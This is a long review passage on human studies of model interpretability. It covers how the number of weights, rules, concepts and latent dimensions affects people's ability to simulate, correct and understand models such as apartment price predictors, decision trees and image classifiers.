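People with the two-feature model also had reason to be wary of it, because they could see six facts that the model didn't use. Decision researchers call this the broken leg problem, after the example of a formula that predicts well how often someone goes to the movies but is no use in the week after that person breaks a leg. Nobody told the participants that in this case the six extra facts would hardly have improved the predictions.

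### Correcting the model on odd apartments

People should not have trusted the model on the last two apartments in the test. Both had too many bathrooms for their size, which made the model's predictions far too high. The researchers always showed these apartments last so that the model's mistakes would not affect people's trust in it on the ordinary apartments.

The first was a real apartment with one bedroom, two bathrooms and 750 square feet that had sold for $649,000. It was the exception to the matched prices, because the two-feature model predicted $1.2 million and the eight-feature model predicted $1.1 million. People without a model estimated its price more accurately than people with one. Among those with a model, people who could see its weights were less accurate than people who couldn't.

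The second was the invented apartment with three bathrooms in 726 square feet, for which both models predicted $1.5 million. Participants who saw the weights estimated its price at about $1.43 million on average, compared with about $1.3 million for those who didn't (*p* = 0.003). The group with the visible two-feature model, which had been best at predicting what the model would do, stayed closest to the mistaken prediction, at $1.48 million.

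The researchers had expected the opposite. The visible weights contain everything a person needs to find the mistake, but the person first has to notice that the apartment is odd. In the second experiment, people who saw the weights again stayed closer to the model's prediction for this apartment (*t*(594) = −4.16).

### Estimating a price before seeing the model

If a person's final estimate is close to the model's prediction, they may have followed the model, or they may have had a similar price in mind all along. The third experiment, which analyzed 999 people, separated the two cases by asking for an estimate before participants saw the model and another one afterward. The researchers then calculated

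weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who first estimates $1.2 million, sees a prediction of $1.6 million and then revises the estimate to $1.4 million has a weight of advice of 0.5. A person who ignores the model scores 0, and one who adopts its prediction scores 1.

Participants gave first estimates for all twelve apartments before they learned anything about the model. In an earlier, smaller trial, the researchers introduced the model after the first apartment. People with the visible two-feature model then gave first estimates for the later apartments that were closer to the model's predictions, apparently because they had started using its weights in their own judgments. Being able to simulate a model can therefore change how people think about prices, whether or not it improves their estimates.

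The planned comparison between the visible two-feature model and the hidden eight-feature model again showed no significant difference (*t*(819) = 1.27, *p* = 0.205). Across all four groups, however, showing people the model's weights raised the weight of advice (*p* = 0.001), while the number of features had no significant effect. The effect of showing the weights was modest, with group averages from 0.55 to 0.64. It also went in the opposite direction from the first experiment, where people who saw the weights stayed slightly farther from the model's predictions on ordinary apartments (*p* = 0.016).

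A fifth group saw the hidden eight-feature model's predictions labeled "Human Expert" and followed them about as closely as people who were told the predictions came from a model.

With the new procedure, people who saw the weights were no longer significantly worse at correcting the model on the unusual apartments (*p* = 0.337 and *p* = 0.847).

### Information overload and anchoring

One of the two reasons Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest is information overload. They mean a crowded display that draws attention away from something important, not the limits of working memory. Visible weights add detail to the screen, which may stop people from noticing that an apartment is odd. In the third experiment, people had already looked at each apartment without the model, so they had a better chance to notice.

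The other explanation is anchoring, people's tendency to stay close to a number they have just seen. In the first two experiments, participants' guesses at the model's prediction stayed on the screen while they estimated the sale price. For the odd apartments, people who could work out the two-feature model's prediction had a high number in front of them. People who couldn't see the model's weights tended to guess lower, apparently because they assumed the model would take the odd layout into account. In the third experiment, the number on the screen was the participant's own first estimate. An earlier version of the paper by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues mentions only overload in its introduction, while the published version includes both explanations.

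The fourth experiment, with 800 people, was designed to test these explanations. It used only the two-feature model and left out the question about what the model would predict, so there was no guess to act as an anchor. Half of the participants saw a red message above each odd apartment that began "Attention: This apartment has an unusual combination". The odd apartments were the 726-square-foot one and a new one with three bathrooms in 350 square feet. The average estimates were:

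| Group | 726 square feet | 350 square feet |
|---|---|---|
| Visible weights, no message | $1.43 million | $1.03 million |
| Hidden weights, no message | $1.32 million | $0.92 million |
| Visible weights, message | $1.27 million | $0.89 million |
| Hidden weights, message | $1.27 million | $0.84 million |
| Model's prediction | $1.5 million | $1.1 million |

Without the message, people who saw the weights again stayed closer to the model's predictions for both apartments (*t* = −3.65 and −3.51). Nobody had made a guess, so anchoring on one's own guess can't fully explain this result.

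With the message, the difference disappeared for the larger apartment (*p* = 0.996) and was not statistically significant for the smaller one (*p* = 0.101). But for the smaller apartment, the message only reduced the difference from about $110,000 to about $50,000, and the published figures imply that this reduction is about 1.4 times its standard error, so the evidence that the message solves the problem comes mainly from the larger apartment.

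The researchers take these results as support for overload, but there are two reasons for doubt. First, the message not only drew attention to the layout but also asked people to take it into account. This could have lowered the estimates of people who had already noticed the extra bathrooms but not adjusted their estimates. Second, if too much detail were the problem, eight visible weights should do more harm than two, but in the first experiment the group with two visible weights stayed closest to the wrong price.

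A short, clear calculation may make a price look justified. Someone who adds $1,050,000 for bathrooms to $726,000 for floor area and subtracts $260,000 can see where the $1.5 million comes from, and may not ask whether the bathrooms are worth that much. The experiments can't show whether this happened, because they didn't record what participants looked at or how they reasoned.

Overload is a more natural explanation for the high simulation error with eight visible weights, but longer arithmetic would also explain it. Researchers may be too quick to blame overload when additional information doesn't help. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a study in which 70 people performed about equally well with small and large amounts of information. The study's researchers attributed this to overload, but the participants might have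 ignored the additional information.

The fourth experiment also did not test whether a warning would work with eight features. The researchers dropped the eight-feature model because the number of features had not seemed to matter much for correcting mistakes. But in their analysis of the third experiment, the number of features did affect how far people moved from the model's price for the 726-square-foot apartment (*p* = 0.001).

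### More features, other models and other people

Testing only two and eight features leaves open how simulation error changes with the number of features. It might rise steadily from two to eight, or jump once there are more than three or four weights to deal with. It might also level off after eight, if people give up calculating and guess. The number of features also isn't the only difference between the models, since the eight-feature model includes the puzzling negative weight for rooms.

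Bathrooms and floor area account for most of the predicted price, so the experiments show how people cope with six additional features that hardly matter. The disadvantage of the larger model might have been greater if all eight features had mattered equally.

In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) showed 796 Mechanical Turk workers explanations of two models that predicted Airbnb prices and asked which model would be more accurate. The number of features shown, from one to 19, had no detectable effect, but the task was so hard that it could hardly have revealed one. People chose correctly 51 to 62 percent of the time, depending on the kind of explanation, and 55 percent of the time when the explanations were random numbers. The task also differed from predicting a model's output, and Dinu and colleagues don't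 dispute the earlier results on simulation.

The apartment experiments do not appear to have been directly replicated in 2025 or 2026, but newer studies have looked at related questions. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people are more willing to use a model when they can see how it works. The model predicted hourly bike rentals from six features. It was additive but not linear, with a separate curve for each feature and a prediction that summed the values from the curves. Showing the curves to some of the 280 participants did not significantly increase their willingness to rely on the model, but letting people adjust its predictions did. This agrees with the apartment experiments on ordinary cases and extends the result to curved relationships. The study didn't vary the number of features or ask people to predict the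 model's output.

*"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) reports a similar finding about mistakes. In its experiment, people who received the most explanatory information followed the model on 89 percent of its errors, compared with 75 percent for the other groups. They also trusted the model more than the baseline group did. The groups differed in the kind of information they received as well as the amount, so the number of dimensions alone can't explain the result.

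All four apartment experiments used laypeople, who had little reason to study the formula carefully. Experts might do better, but explanations don't always help them find a model's mistakes. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites a study of 457 clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure, in which explanations did not help them recognize that an AI was biased.

Even experts can have trouble with simulation. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) tested 25 people, from novices to experts, on two kinds of additive model in which the effect of one feature can depend on another. Participants estimated feature contributions and reasoned about how changes would affect the prediction. The form of the model made a difference even among the 13 who rated themselves advanced or expert, although the researchers did not balance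 the order in which people saw the two models. Nobody has given experts the apartment test with two and eight weights.

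## Longer rules and larger decision trees

Anyone who calculates a linear model's output needs every weight, so each added feature means more arithmetic. A reader using rules can skip those that don't apply to the case. Ten rules may take little more work than two if the reader quickly finds the one that applies.

In most experiments on rules and trees, longer explanations slowed people down without making them much less accurate. The delay depended on what the researchers added and how much of it people needed to answer the question.

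### Four ways to lengthen a decision set

A decision set is a list of if-then rules. Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, tested people on decision sets that supposedly recommended meals to aliens, a subject on which nobody has prior knowledge. A small set in the same style has two lines:

- snowing or sleepy → fruit or grains
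- rainy and weekend → dairy

On a rainy weekend, the system recommends dairy. The researchers lengthened their sets in four ways, which would change this one as follows:

| Change | Example |
|---|---|
| More lines | Add "laughing → vegetables" |
| Longer lines | Change the second rule to "rainy and weekend → dairy and (vegetables or spices)" |
| New terms | Add "coughing or checking the news → windy" and change the second rule to "windy and weekend → dairy" |
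| Repeated conditions | Change the first rule to "snowing or weekend → fruit or grains", so that "weekend" appears twice |

The researchers call the new terms "cognitive chunks", but a term like "windy" isn't yet a chunk in the psychologist's sense, because the reader has only just seen it and has to look up what it stands for. The researchers also tested rules that contain the whole definition instead of the name, such as "(coughing or checking the news) and weekend → dairy".

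In 2018, 600 people from Mechanical Turk did a verification task. They saw the decision set, a recommended meal and observations about an alien, and said whether the meal was consistent with the rules. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) recruited 900 more people and added two tasks. In the forward simulation task, participants chose the food groups that the system would recommend. In the counterfactual task, they said whether changing one observation would change whether the recommendation was right. Both teams ran every experiment twice with the same logic, once with meals and once with medicines.

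Participants were supposed to put accuracy first and speed second. The researchers dropped everyone who failed the practice questions, along with a few people who took a very long time on a single question. This left 452 people in 2018 and 367 in 2019.

### The cost in time, accuracy and satisfaction

These are the estimated extra seconds per correct answer, with meals first and medicines second:

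| Change | Narayanan and colleagues, verification | Lage and colleagues, all three tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 3.8 / 3.3 | 1.0 / 1.2 |
| One more term in each output | 1.3 / 1.7 | 1.6 / 2.4 |
| One more new term | 8.4 / 4.6 | 5.9 / 6.0 |
| One more repetition of a condition | 2.4 / 2.1 | 0.9 / 1.9 |
| Naming new terms instead of writing them out | 15.3 / 11.8 | 7.9 / 13.0 |

New terms slowed people down the most in the 2019 study. Going from one new term to five added about 24 seconds, going from two lines to ten added eight or nine, and lengthening each output from two terms to five added five to seven. Repeating conditions had no statistically significant effect, and the effects of more lines and longer outputs were significant only for medicines.

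The comparison is slightly biased against new terms, because the researchers wrote the questions so that people needed every new term to reach the answer but could skip most of the extra lines. A line that people have to use might add far more than one second.

Named terms slowed participants down, though both teams had expected them to save time. Naming adds a line for each term, or three lines on average in these experiments. Using the 2018 figure for time per line, the added lines would account for 10 or 11 of the 12 to 15 extra seconds, but using the 2019 figure, they would account for only about three of the 8 to 13. The rest may come from searching, since a reader who meets "windy" in a rule has to find its definition on another line and then return. Familiar terms might not require this search, just as a clinician doesn't need to look up "neurological disorder", but the experiments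 included no terms that participants already knew in this way.

Accuracy hardly changed. In 2019, none of the four kinds of length affected it significantly. In the 2018 experiments with medicines, it fell slightly with more lines and rose slightly with more new terms. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that harder material sometimes makes people think more carefully.

But these experiments were likely to miss losses in accuracy, because participants could take as long as they liked and the researchers had already excluded people who made mistakes during practice. When Lage and colleagues set time limits or asked for quick answers in pilot studies, accuracy was much lower. A doctor with two minutes per patient might therefore make more mistakes with longer rules, even though the participants in these experiments only took longer to answer.

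Participants were generally less satisfied with the explanations that took them longer to use. On a scale from 1 (very easy to use) to 5 (very hard), going from one new term to five raised the rating by 0.7 to 1.0 points, and going from two lines to ten raised it by 0.4. Longer outputs raised it by about 0.35 and repeated conditions by at most 0.2. Lage and colleagues point out that faster work means higher hourly pay on Mechanical Turk, which may be why participants disliked slow questions.

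The task affected response time as much as the length did. Verification took 4 to 16 seconds longer than forward simulation, and the counterfactual task took 9 to 21 seconds longer. Oddly, people needed more time to check a recommendation than to produce one. Lage and colleagues think participants first worked out the system's answer and then compared it with the one on the screen.

People also rated the counterfactual task 0.3 to 1.0 points harder and made more mistakes on it. In the experiment on lines and outputs, the odds of a correct answer were about a fifth to a quarter of those for forward simulation. Lage and colleagues report that extra length had similar effects in all three tasks, but the evidence comes from graphs rather than a formal test, because their statistical model estimates a single effect of length for the three tasks together.

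### Counting the steps to one answer

The operation counts in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* put all models on a single scale. To get them, the researchers modified the programs that run each model. In a decision tree, each condition on the path takes three operations: fetching a value, checking whether the path has ended, and comparing the value with a threshold. The end of the path takes two more. For a path with *d* conditions, this gives

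operations = 3*d* + 2

A path with five conditions takes 17 operations and a path with ten takes 32, even if both belong to the same tree.

The study recruited 1,000 people through Prolific, a site for finding research participants. The researchers analyzed the 930 who passed a simple addition check and said they had tried their best. Each person worked through a decision tree, a small neural network and a logistic regression, which is a linear model that turns its total into a probability. The models used two, three or five made-up features with names like "a" and "b". For the neural network and the logistic regression, the screen had a box for each step of the arithmetic.

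Participants first calculated the model's yes-or-no output for one input. They then gave its output for a slightly changed input, with their earlier calculations still visible but no boxes for new ones. The shares of correct answers were:

| Model | Original input | Changed input | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

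A person who guessed would get half the answers right in every column except the last, where they would get about a quarter right. The neural network's 54 percent was not significantly better than guessing after the researchers corrected for the 28 tests they had considered.

People took longer as the number of operations rose, and some spent more than 30 minutes on a neural network. The researchers had planned to include ten features, but dropped the idea when pilot participants took too long with fewer features.

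The link between operations and accuracy is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. Accuracy clearly fell as the number of operations rose for decision trees, but there was no clear trend for the other two models. The researchers suggest that people may struggle beyond about 100 operations, but only neural networks had that many, so the type of model could be the cause. The total count also treats all operations as equal work, although checking whether 13 is more than 11 is easier for most people than multiplying −220 by −0.09.

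For trees, the length of the path to an answer matters more than the total size. In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016) gave 69 researchers and students trees that sorted animals into classes such as mammals and birds. The trees had three to eleven leaves, the end points that hold the answers. Piltaver and colleagues recorded how deep into the tree a person had to go to answer each question.

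When participants only had to classify an animal, answers deeper in the tree took them significantly longer in 13 of 18 comparisons. Depth had no visible effect on accuracy, which was 97.6 percent overall. The number of leaves also affected response time, but less strongly.

The total size mattered more when a question required people to look through the tree. In one task, participants had to find an unusual property of a class, such as not flying for birds. They were right 73 percent of the time overall, with experts in data mining scoring 89 percent and students 64 percent. When asked which properties of an animal would have to change to put it in another class, experts scored 96 percent and students 83 percent. Training evidently helps with these questions. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* reports many more errors on trees, perhaps partly because it tested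 ordinary online participants and used meaningless feature names.

### Reading rules and remembering them

Explanations with the same content can also differ in form. *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011) compared three ways to present a classifier. According to Piltaver and colleagues, its results favored decision tables in which each case matches exactly one entry. All participants were business students who had never used any of the formats.

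In a 2026 study, Bin Rawshan and colleagues compared rules with weights and developed CoXAM, a successor to the CoAX memory model. Each of their 340 participants did 40 forward and 40 counterfactual trials on wines or mushrooms with six attributes. One group received a decision tree, another received a table of weights, and a third saw one or the other at random. On some trials the researchers hid the explanation, so people had to rely on memory. The explanations agreed with the AI on 90 percent of the cases, so someone who followed them perfectly would score 90 percent.

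People correctly predicted the AI's answer for 78.7 percent of mushrooms and 74.8 percent of wines with the tree on the screen, and for 63.9 percent of each without it. Hiding the explanation did not significantly change accuracy for people who had weights or a mixture.

Neither the weights nor the tree was better overall. When participants worked from memory, those who had learned the weights did better on wine than those who had learned the tree (72.3 against 63.9 percent). With the explanation visible, the tree was better for mushrooms (78.7 against 65.6 percent). The researchers say this is likely because the mushroom data is less linear and its tree was slightly smaller. Because people scored low on mushrooms even with the weights visible, they had little accuracy to lose when the weights were hidden, so a small drop isn't good evidence that they remembered the weights.

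A decision tree is hard to remember because each step depends on the one before. A person has to recall the first attribute and its threshold, then which condition comes next, and so on. If they forget one condition, they can't reach the later ones, whereas someone who forgets one of six weights can still make a reasonable guess from the other five. Many participants in an earlier think-aloud study didn't try to remember the weights as numbers. They remembered, for example, that a wide mushroom suggested one type, and judged from that.

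CoXAM's memory equation suggests another reason. It extends CoAX's forgetting formula to facts that a person uses more than once, and gives each fact an activation

*A* = ln(Σ 1/√*tⱼ*) − *m* + *ε*

where *tⱼ* is the time since the person's *j*-th use of the fact, *m* counts mismatches between the fact and what the person is trying to recall, and *ε* is random noise. Facts that a person uses often have higher activations and are easier to recall.

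Every case uses the top condition of a tree, but in a full tree with three levels, each bottom condition applies to one case in four on average. Suppose a person has used the top condition in each of the last eight cases, and one of the bottom conditions four and eight cases ago. If we measure time in cases and ignore *m* and *ε*, the activation is about 1.5 for the top condition and −0.2 for the bottom one. The person may then remember how the tree starts but not how it ends. A person who goes through all the weights for every case practices each weight equally.

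The simulated participants show the same pattern as people. When they followed the mushroom tree, their accuracy fell from 74.6 to 63.2 percent once the tree was hidden. When they judged wines from a rough sense of the weights, it fell only from 75.5 to 73.5 percent. Across all forward conditions, CoXAM's accuracy correlated with people's at 0.91. But Bin Rawshan and colleagues had fitted the model to the same people's answers, so this agreement is not an independent test of the memory account.

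They also varied the size of the explanations. Some participants had a tree with two levels and others a tree with three, and some had three weights and others six. Size made no significant difference. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the apartment experiments, where people did much worse with eight weights than with two, because the differences in size here were small. A third level adds only one condition to a path, and people who had six weights could concentrate on the largest. The study also had only about 28 people for each combination of data, explanation and size, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

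### Why it is harder to change an answer than to predict it

In the counterfactual task, people tried to change the AI's answer about a wine by adjusting one attribute. They succeeded 43.6 percent of the time with weights and 26.8 percent with rules, both far below their scores on the forward task. For mushrooms, the results with weights and rules did not differ significantly.

Part of the difficulty is that people have to reason backward. With weights, they need the size of the total and not only its sign. If *S* is the total and *w* is the weight of the attribute they choose, the change that brings the total to zero is

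Δ*x* = −*S*/*w*

and they have to go slightly further to cross it. In the think-aloud study, one participant had a total of 290 and a weight of 90 for mushroom height, so the height had to fall by a little over 3. If the attribute can't move that far, the person has to start again with another one.

In a tree, people usually changed the attribute at the top or the bottom of the path. Crossing the top threshold sends the case down a different branch, but that branch may lead to the same answer. Others repeated a change from an earlier case. CoXAM attributed about 43 percent of the trials in the rules group to this habit, and simulated participants who followed it succeeded only 21 to 33 percent of the time.

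The scoring also made the task harder, because an attempt succeeded only if the AI's answer changed, but participants worked from a simplified explanation of the AI. They had to keep changes small, so they often stopped just past the explanation's threshold, where the AI might not have changed its answer yet. The simulated participants who moved a wine across a threshold in the visible tree changed the tree's answer 61 percent of the time, but the AI's answer only 33 percent of the time. Many of the failures therefore reflect how poorly the explanation matched the AI more than how poorly the person understood the explanation.

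The test in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* avoided both problems. The researchers changed the input themselves, asked participants only for the new output, and gave them the actual model instead of an approximation. With decision trees, people did just as well on the changed input as on the original.

### When a longer explanation helps

Some researchers have found that people benefit from more information. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too much, too little, or just right?*, varied the soundness (telling nothing but the truth) and completeness (telling the whole truth) of explanations for a recommendation system. According to Lage and colleagues' summary, completeness was important for people to form an accurate picture of how the system worked.

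This is compatible with the results on decision sets, because the extra length had a different purpose. In the alien experiments, every decision set fully described its own imaginary system. A ten-line set described a more complicated system than a two-line set, so the researchers measured the drawbacks of length but none of its benefits. When Kulesza and colleagues made an explanation more complete, participants learned more about the same system.

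The benefit can be large. Suppose a system has two possible outputs and ten rules that each cover a different tenth of the cases. Someone who knows only two of the rules gets 20 percent of cases right from the rules and half of the remaining 80 percent by guessing, for a total of 60 percent. Someone who has all ten does better if they make mistakes on fewer than 40 percent of cases. Accuracy fell by much less than that in the decision-set experiments.

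How people receive information may decide whether they can use it. In *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* (2026), people read either short or detailed explanations of an AI system's training data, then critiqued the system. Detailed explanations were not consistently better than summaries when people saw everything at once. People who could open the details step by step took in much more of the content, and rated the mental effort about the same as people who had only a summary. The study didn't test whether people could predict the system's outputs.

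Lage and colleagues also cite a 2011 study by Allahyari and Lavesson as evidence that larger models can be easier to understand. But Piltaver and colleagues, who based one of their own tasks on that study, describe the opposite result, in which the 50 students who compared pairs of models found the more complex ones less understandable.

It also measured opinions, which can differ from performance. In Piltaver and colleagues' own survey, people's ratings of how hard whole trees were to understand correlated at 0.97 with the number of leaves, and more than 90 percent preferred a tree with four leaves to one with ten. Yet the time they needed to classify an animal depended mostly on how far down the tree they had to go. People can therefore rate a large tree poorly even if they could easily use it for their most common cases, provided the answers to those cases are near the top.

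## Many concepts, words, pixels and latent dimensions

Explanations of models that work with images or text are usually much longer than ten rules or eight weights. One explanation of why a model labeled a photograph "bedroom" lists 37 concepts, each with a positive or negative weight. A bed adds 4.2 to the score for "bedroom", a coffee table subtracts 1.5, and sky adds 1.3. The last concept, a flower, subtracts 0.1.

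Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) give this example in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* and point out that some methods use far more concepts. Network Dissection, which labels the internal units of an image model with concepts, uses 1,197. Concept bottleneck models, which recognize concepts first and then base their predictions on them, used 112 to identify birds. Ramaswamy and colleagues wanted to know how many concepts people can handle.

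### Ticking off concepts in a photograph

The 125 participants came from Mechanical Turk. Most got photographs with a checklist of 8, 16 or 32 concepts and ticked the ones they could see. The computer then added the weights of the ticked concepts to score each of four possible scenes, and the participant chose the scene they thought the model would predict. A separate group had no concepts and judged from ten example photographs of each scene.

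The instructions used a golf course as an example to explain the scoring. Grass adds 2.61 to the golf course score and sky adds 1.85, while buildings, walls and roads subtract from it. A fixed adjustment of 3.71 is also added. A photograph with grass and sky but nothing else on the list scores 2.61 + 1.85 + 3.71 = 8.17. If the participant overlooks the grass, the score is only 5.56, and another scene may score higher.

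| Explanation | Median time per photograph | Share of visible concepts found | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 seconds | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 seconds | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 seconds | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example photographs | 11.6 seconds | – | 60.0% |

People with longer lists took more time overall but less per concept, about 2.2 seconds with 8 concepts and 1.4 seconds with 32. They also found a smaller share of the concepts in the photograph, but accuracy stayed about the same.

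Accuracy means something different here than in the apartment experiments. For the three concept groups, the researchers used the scene that scored highest given each person's ticks, not the scene the person chose. They had also picked only photographs for which the explanation agreed with the model, so anyone who ticked every concept correctly would have scored 100 percent. Because the computer did all the arithmetic, people could lose points only by misjudging what was in the photograph. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether people can combine 32 weights in their heads.

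Accuracy can stay the same while people miss more concepts if the ones they miss have small weights. In one explanation shown to the 32-concept group, a skyscraper changed a scene's score by 2.73 and a mountain by 0.07, so someone who misses the mountain will almost always get the same answer.

The study could also easily have missed a real ten-point drop in accuracy between 8 and 32 concepts. The 32-concept group had 50 people, the other groups had 25 each, and accuracy varied a lot from person to person. For the same reasons, the small advantage of concepts over example photographs may be due to chance.

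### Where the limit of 32 concepts comes from

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend keeping explanations under 32 concepts and call this number an upper bound. Their accuracy results don't support this bound, since people did about as well with 32 concepts as with 8, and nobody did the task with more than 32.

The limit of 32 concepts comes mostly from a question about preferences. Participants saw a chart of how often explanations of different sizes matched the model's predictions, and then chose the size they preferred. 28 percent chose 8 concepts, 33 percent chose 16, 21 percent chose 32 and 6 percent chose 64, which leaves 12 percent for 4 concepts. So 94 percent preferred 32 concepts or fewer, but 73 percent preferred 16 or fewer, and the same answers could have justified a limit of 16.

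The votes also depended on the chart, which showed that larger explanations matched the model more often. One participant chose 16 concepts because the improvement beyond that looked small, and more people might have voted for 64 if its bar had been much taller. The researchers say that developers looking for errors in a model may accept longer explanations than ordinary users.

The best sign of a practical limit is that people in the 32-concept group saw five photographs instead of ten, because the full set was too long and overwhelming. This suggests that few people would go through 32 concepts repeatedly for modest pay. Someone with a single important photograph to check might be more patient.

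Later papers treat the limit of 32 concepts as better established than it is. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *UFO*, wrote that people can realistically reason with only a small number of concepts, typically 16 or 32, and used 16 in their main experiments. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, cite 32 as a strict upper bound and add that accuracy was highest with 8 concepts. Average accuracy was highest with 8, but only by 1.2 points over 32, a difference far too small to be meaningful in a study of this size.

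Canizales and colleagues need a limit less than most researchers do, because their method looks for the smallest sets of concepts sufficient to preserve or change a prediction. It starts from vocabularies of 150 to 300 concepts, but sets of one or two usually applied to more images than larger sets did. Even with a large vocabulary of concepts, a model can therefore have short explanations for many of its predictions.

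*Clarity* (2026) describes an experiment in which people judged whether an image model was right by looking at a list of concepts, colored green if they supported the model's answer and red if they opposed it. To avoid overwhelming participants, the researchers showed at most 70 concepts, more than twice the supposed upper bound.

A longer list may also add very little. *Clarity* compares two explanations of a photograph of chaparral, a kind of shrubland. Thirteen concepts truly applied to the photograph. One method selected 20 concepts, 10 of them correct. The other selected 54, 11 of them correct, so its reader has to go through 34 more concepts to find one more correct one.

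Even a list of concepts that is easy to learn may be a poor guide to the model. Ramaswamy and colleagues explained the same image model using two different collections of labeled photographs. With one collection, the main concepts for "hockey arena" included grandstand, goal and ice rink, while with the other they were plaything and road.

### Sliders for latent dimensions

Unlike concepts, latent dimensions don't come with names, so people have to work out what each one does. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested how well people can do this with models that turn a few latent dimensions into a picture.

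Participants saw a starting picture and a target, and used one slider per dimension to make the first match the second. A percentage on the screen showed how closely the two matched. For pictures of handwritten digits, participants succeeded when the match reached 75 percent, and they could skip a picture after 45 seconds.

This task, called interactive reconstruction, resembles the original form of counterfactual simulation because the person looks for a change that produces a particular output. But the picture changes as they move a slider, so they don't have to predict anything.

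Ross and colleagues compared several models of handwritten digits. The tangled model in the table below is a plain autoencoder, which learns to compress pictures and restore them. Nothing in its training makes each latent dimension meaningful on its own, so moving one slider may change a digit's shape, slant and thickness all at once. They trained the structured model in the table to separate which digit it draws from how it draws it. That model has a row of buttons for choosing the digit, and sliders that each mostly control one aspect of style.

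For each version of a model, 15 Mechanical Turk participants tried to rebuild seven pictures. The researchers calculated a person's error by adding up the squared difference between the person's picture and the target over the time the person spent trying, so someone who got close to the target quickly had a low error.

| Model | Latent dimensions | Pictures rebuilt | Error (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
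| Tangled | 5 | 38% | 15.7 |
| Tangled | 10 | 35% | 47.8 |
| Structured | 5 | 73% | 6.3 |
| Structured | 10 | 71% | 7.6 |

Doubling the number of dimensions tripled the error for the tangled model but raised it by only a fifth for the structured one. The structured model was easier even though its buttons gave people an extra control.

The evidence that structure matters is stronger than the evidence that the number of dimensions does. Ross and colleagues ran 435 statistical tests, so they required a *p*-value below 0.00011 to limit false alarms. The difference in error between the two five-dimensional models meets this threshold (*p* < 0.0001), but the tangled model's increase in error from five dimensions to ten does not (*p* = 0.002). The structured model's increase was not significant by any standard. Still, the published averages imply that error increased more for the tangled model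 than for the structured one, by about 3.4 times the standard error of that difference, so the extra dimensions are unlikely to have been equally harmful to both.

The share of pictures rebuilt hardly fell for either model, but this is misleading because the researchers kept only people who had rebuilt at least one of the seven pictures. Excluding the rest can make a hard explanation look easier than it is. With ten dimensions, 88 percent of participants met the requirement for the structured model and only 42 percent for the tangled one. If we count everyone who failed it as having rebuilt nothing, the shares become about 62 percent for the structured model and 15 percent for the tangled one.

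The models with five and ten sliders also differed in other ways. With ten dimensions instead of five, the tangled model restores digits much more accurately (its average error on new pictures falls from 15.5 to 7.2), so it can draw a wider range of pictures, which gives people more ways to go wrong. The structured model restores digits about equally well with five dimensions and with ten (20.8 and 20.7), so its extra sliders may not do much. People may have coped with its ten dimensions because they could ignore several.

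Ross and colleagues also asked ten students to think aloud as they worked, five with the five-dimensional models and five with the ten-dimensional ones. On average, only one student in five could name any of the tangled model's sliders, while all of them could name at least one of the structured model's. When asked whether they understood many of the structured model's dimensions, students with ten dimensions rated their agreement at 2.4 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.6 for those with five.

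Students who couldn't work out what the sliders did moved them one at a time and watched the percentage. One said this took so little thought that they could "hold a conversation" while doing it. A person can therefore rebuild some pictures without understanding the model, though this usually takes longer. Forward simulation doesn't allow such trial and error.

Participants in the study used at most ten dimensions plus the row of buttons. Ross and colleagues suspect that the limits of working memory would keep people from understanding a model with 100 latent dimensions, unless only a few dimensions mattered at a time.

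### Asking about one dimension at a time

Ross and colleagues also tested models with many latent dimensions by asking about each dimension separately. They showed people a picture and asked whether one of its dimensions was low, medium or high. To help, they provided other pictures in which that dimension varied.

This experiment used simple shapes and curves that the researchers could describe exactly. Each shape had five properties: type, size, rotation, and horizontal and vertical position. Because the properties were known, the researchers could build an ideal model with one slider for each and compare it with an autoencoder whose dimensions were entangled. Each combination of task and picture type had 15 participants, who tried both models and a third that fell between them.

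When people rebuilt pictures with sliders, they did far better with the ideal model than with the tangled one. They succeeded with 75 percent of shapes, compared with 15 percent, and with 83 percent of curves, compared with 34 percent. When they answered questions about single dimensions, none of the differences between models met the researchers' standard of significance. In one version of the test for curves, people even did better with the tangled model, answering 81 percent of questions correctly, compared with 65 percent for the ideal one (*p* = 0.003).

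Part of the problem was that some simple properties make unfair questions. A shape that has rotated almost a full turn looks the same as one that has barely rotated, so people can't tell "high" from "low" even if they know the slider controls rotation. The tangled model's questions were sometimes too easy, because all of its "high" examples looked alike and people could find the answer by matching pictures. One student called this "blind trust" in visual matching.

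The questions also did not cover how the dimensions interact. A tangled model is hard to use because a person rebuilding a picture has to know how moving one slider changes where the others should be set.

### Linear models with a weight for every word

In a simple text classifier, each word in the vocabulary is a feature with its own weight, so even a linear model can have thousands of features. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people could predict the output of such a model, which classified hotel reviews as genuine or fake. The model was right about 88 percent of the time, while people manage only about 60 percent, so participants had little useful knowledge of their own to rely on.

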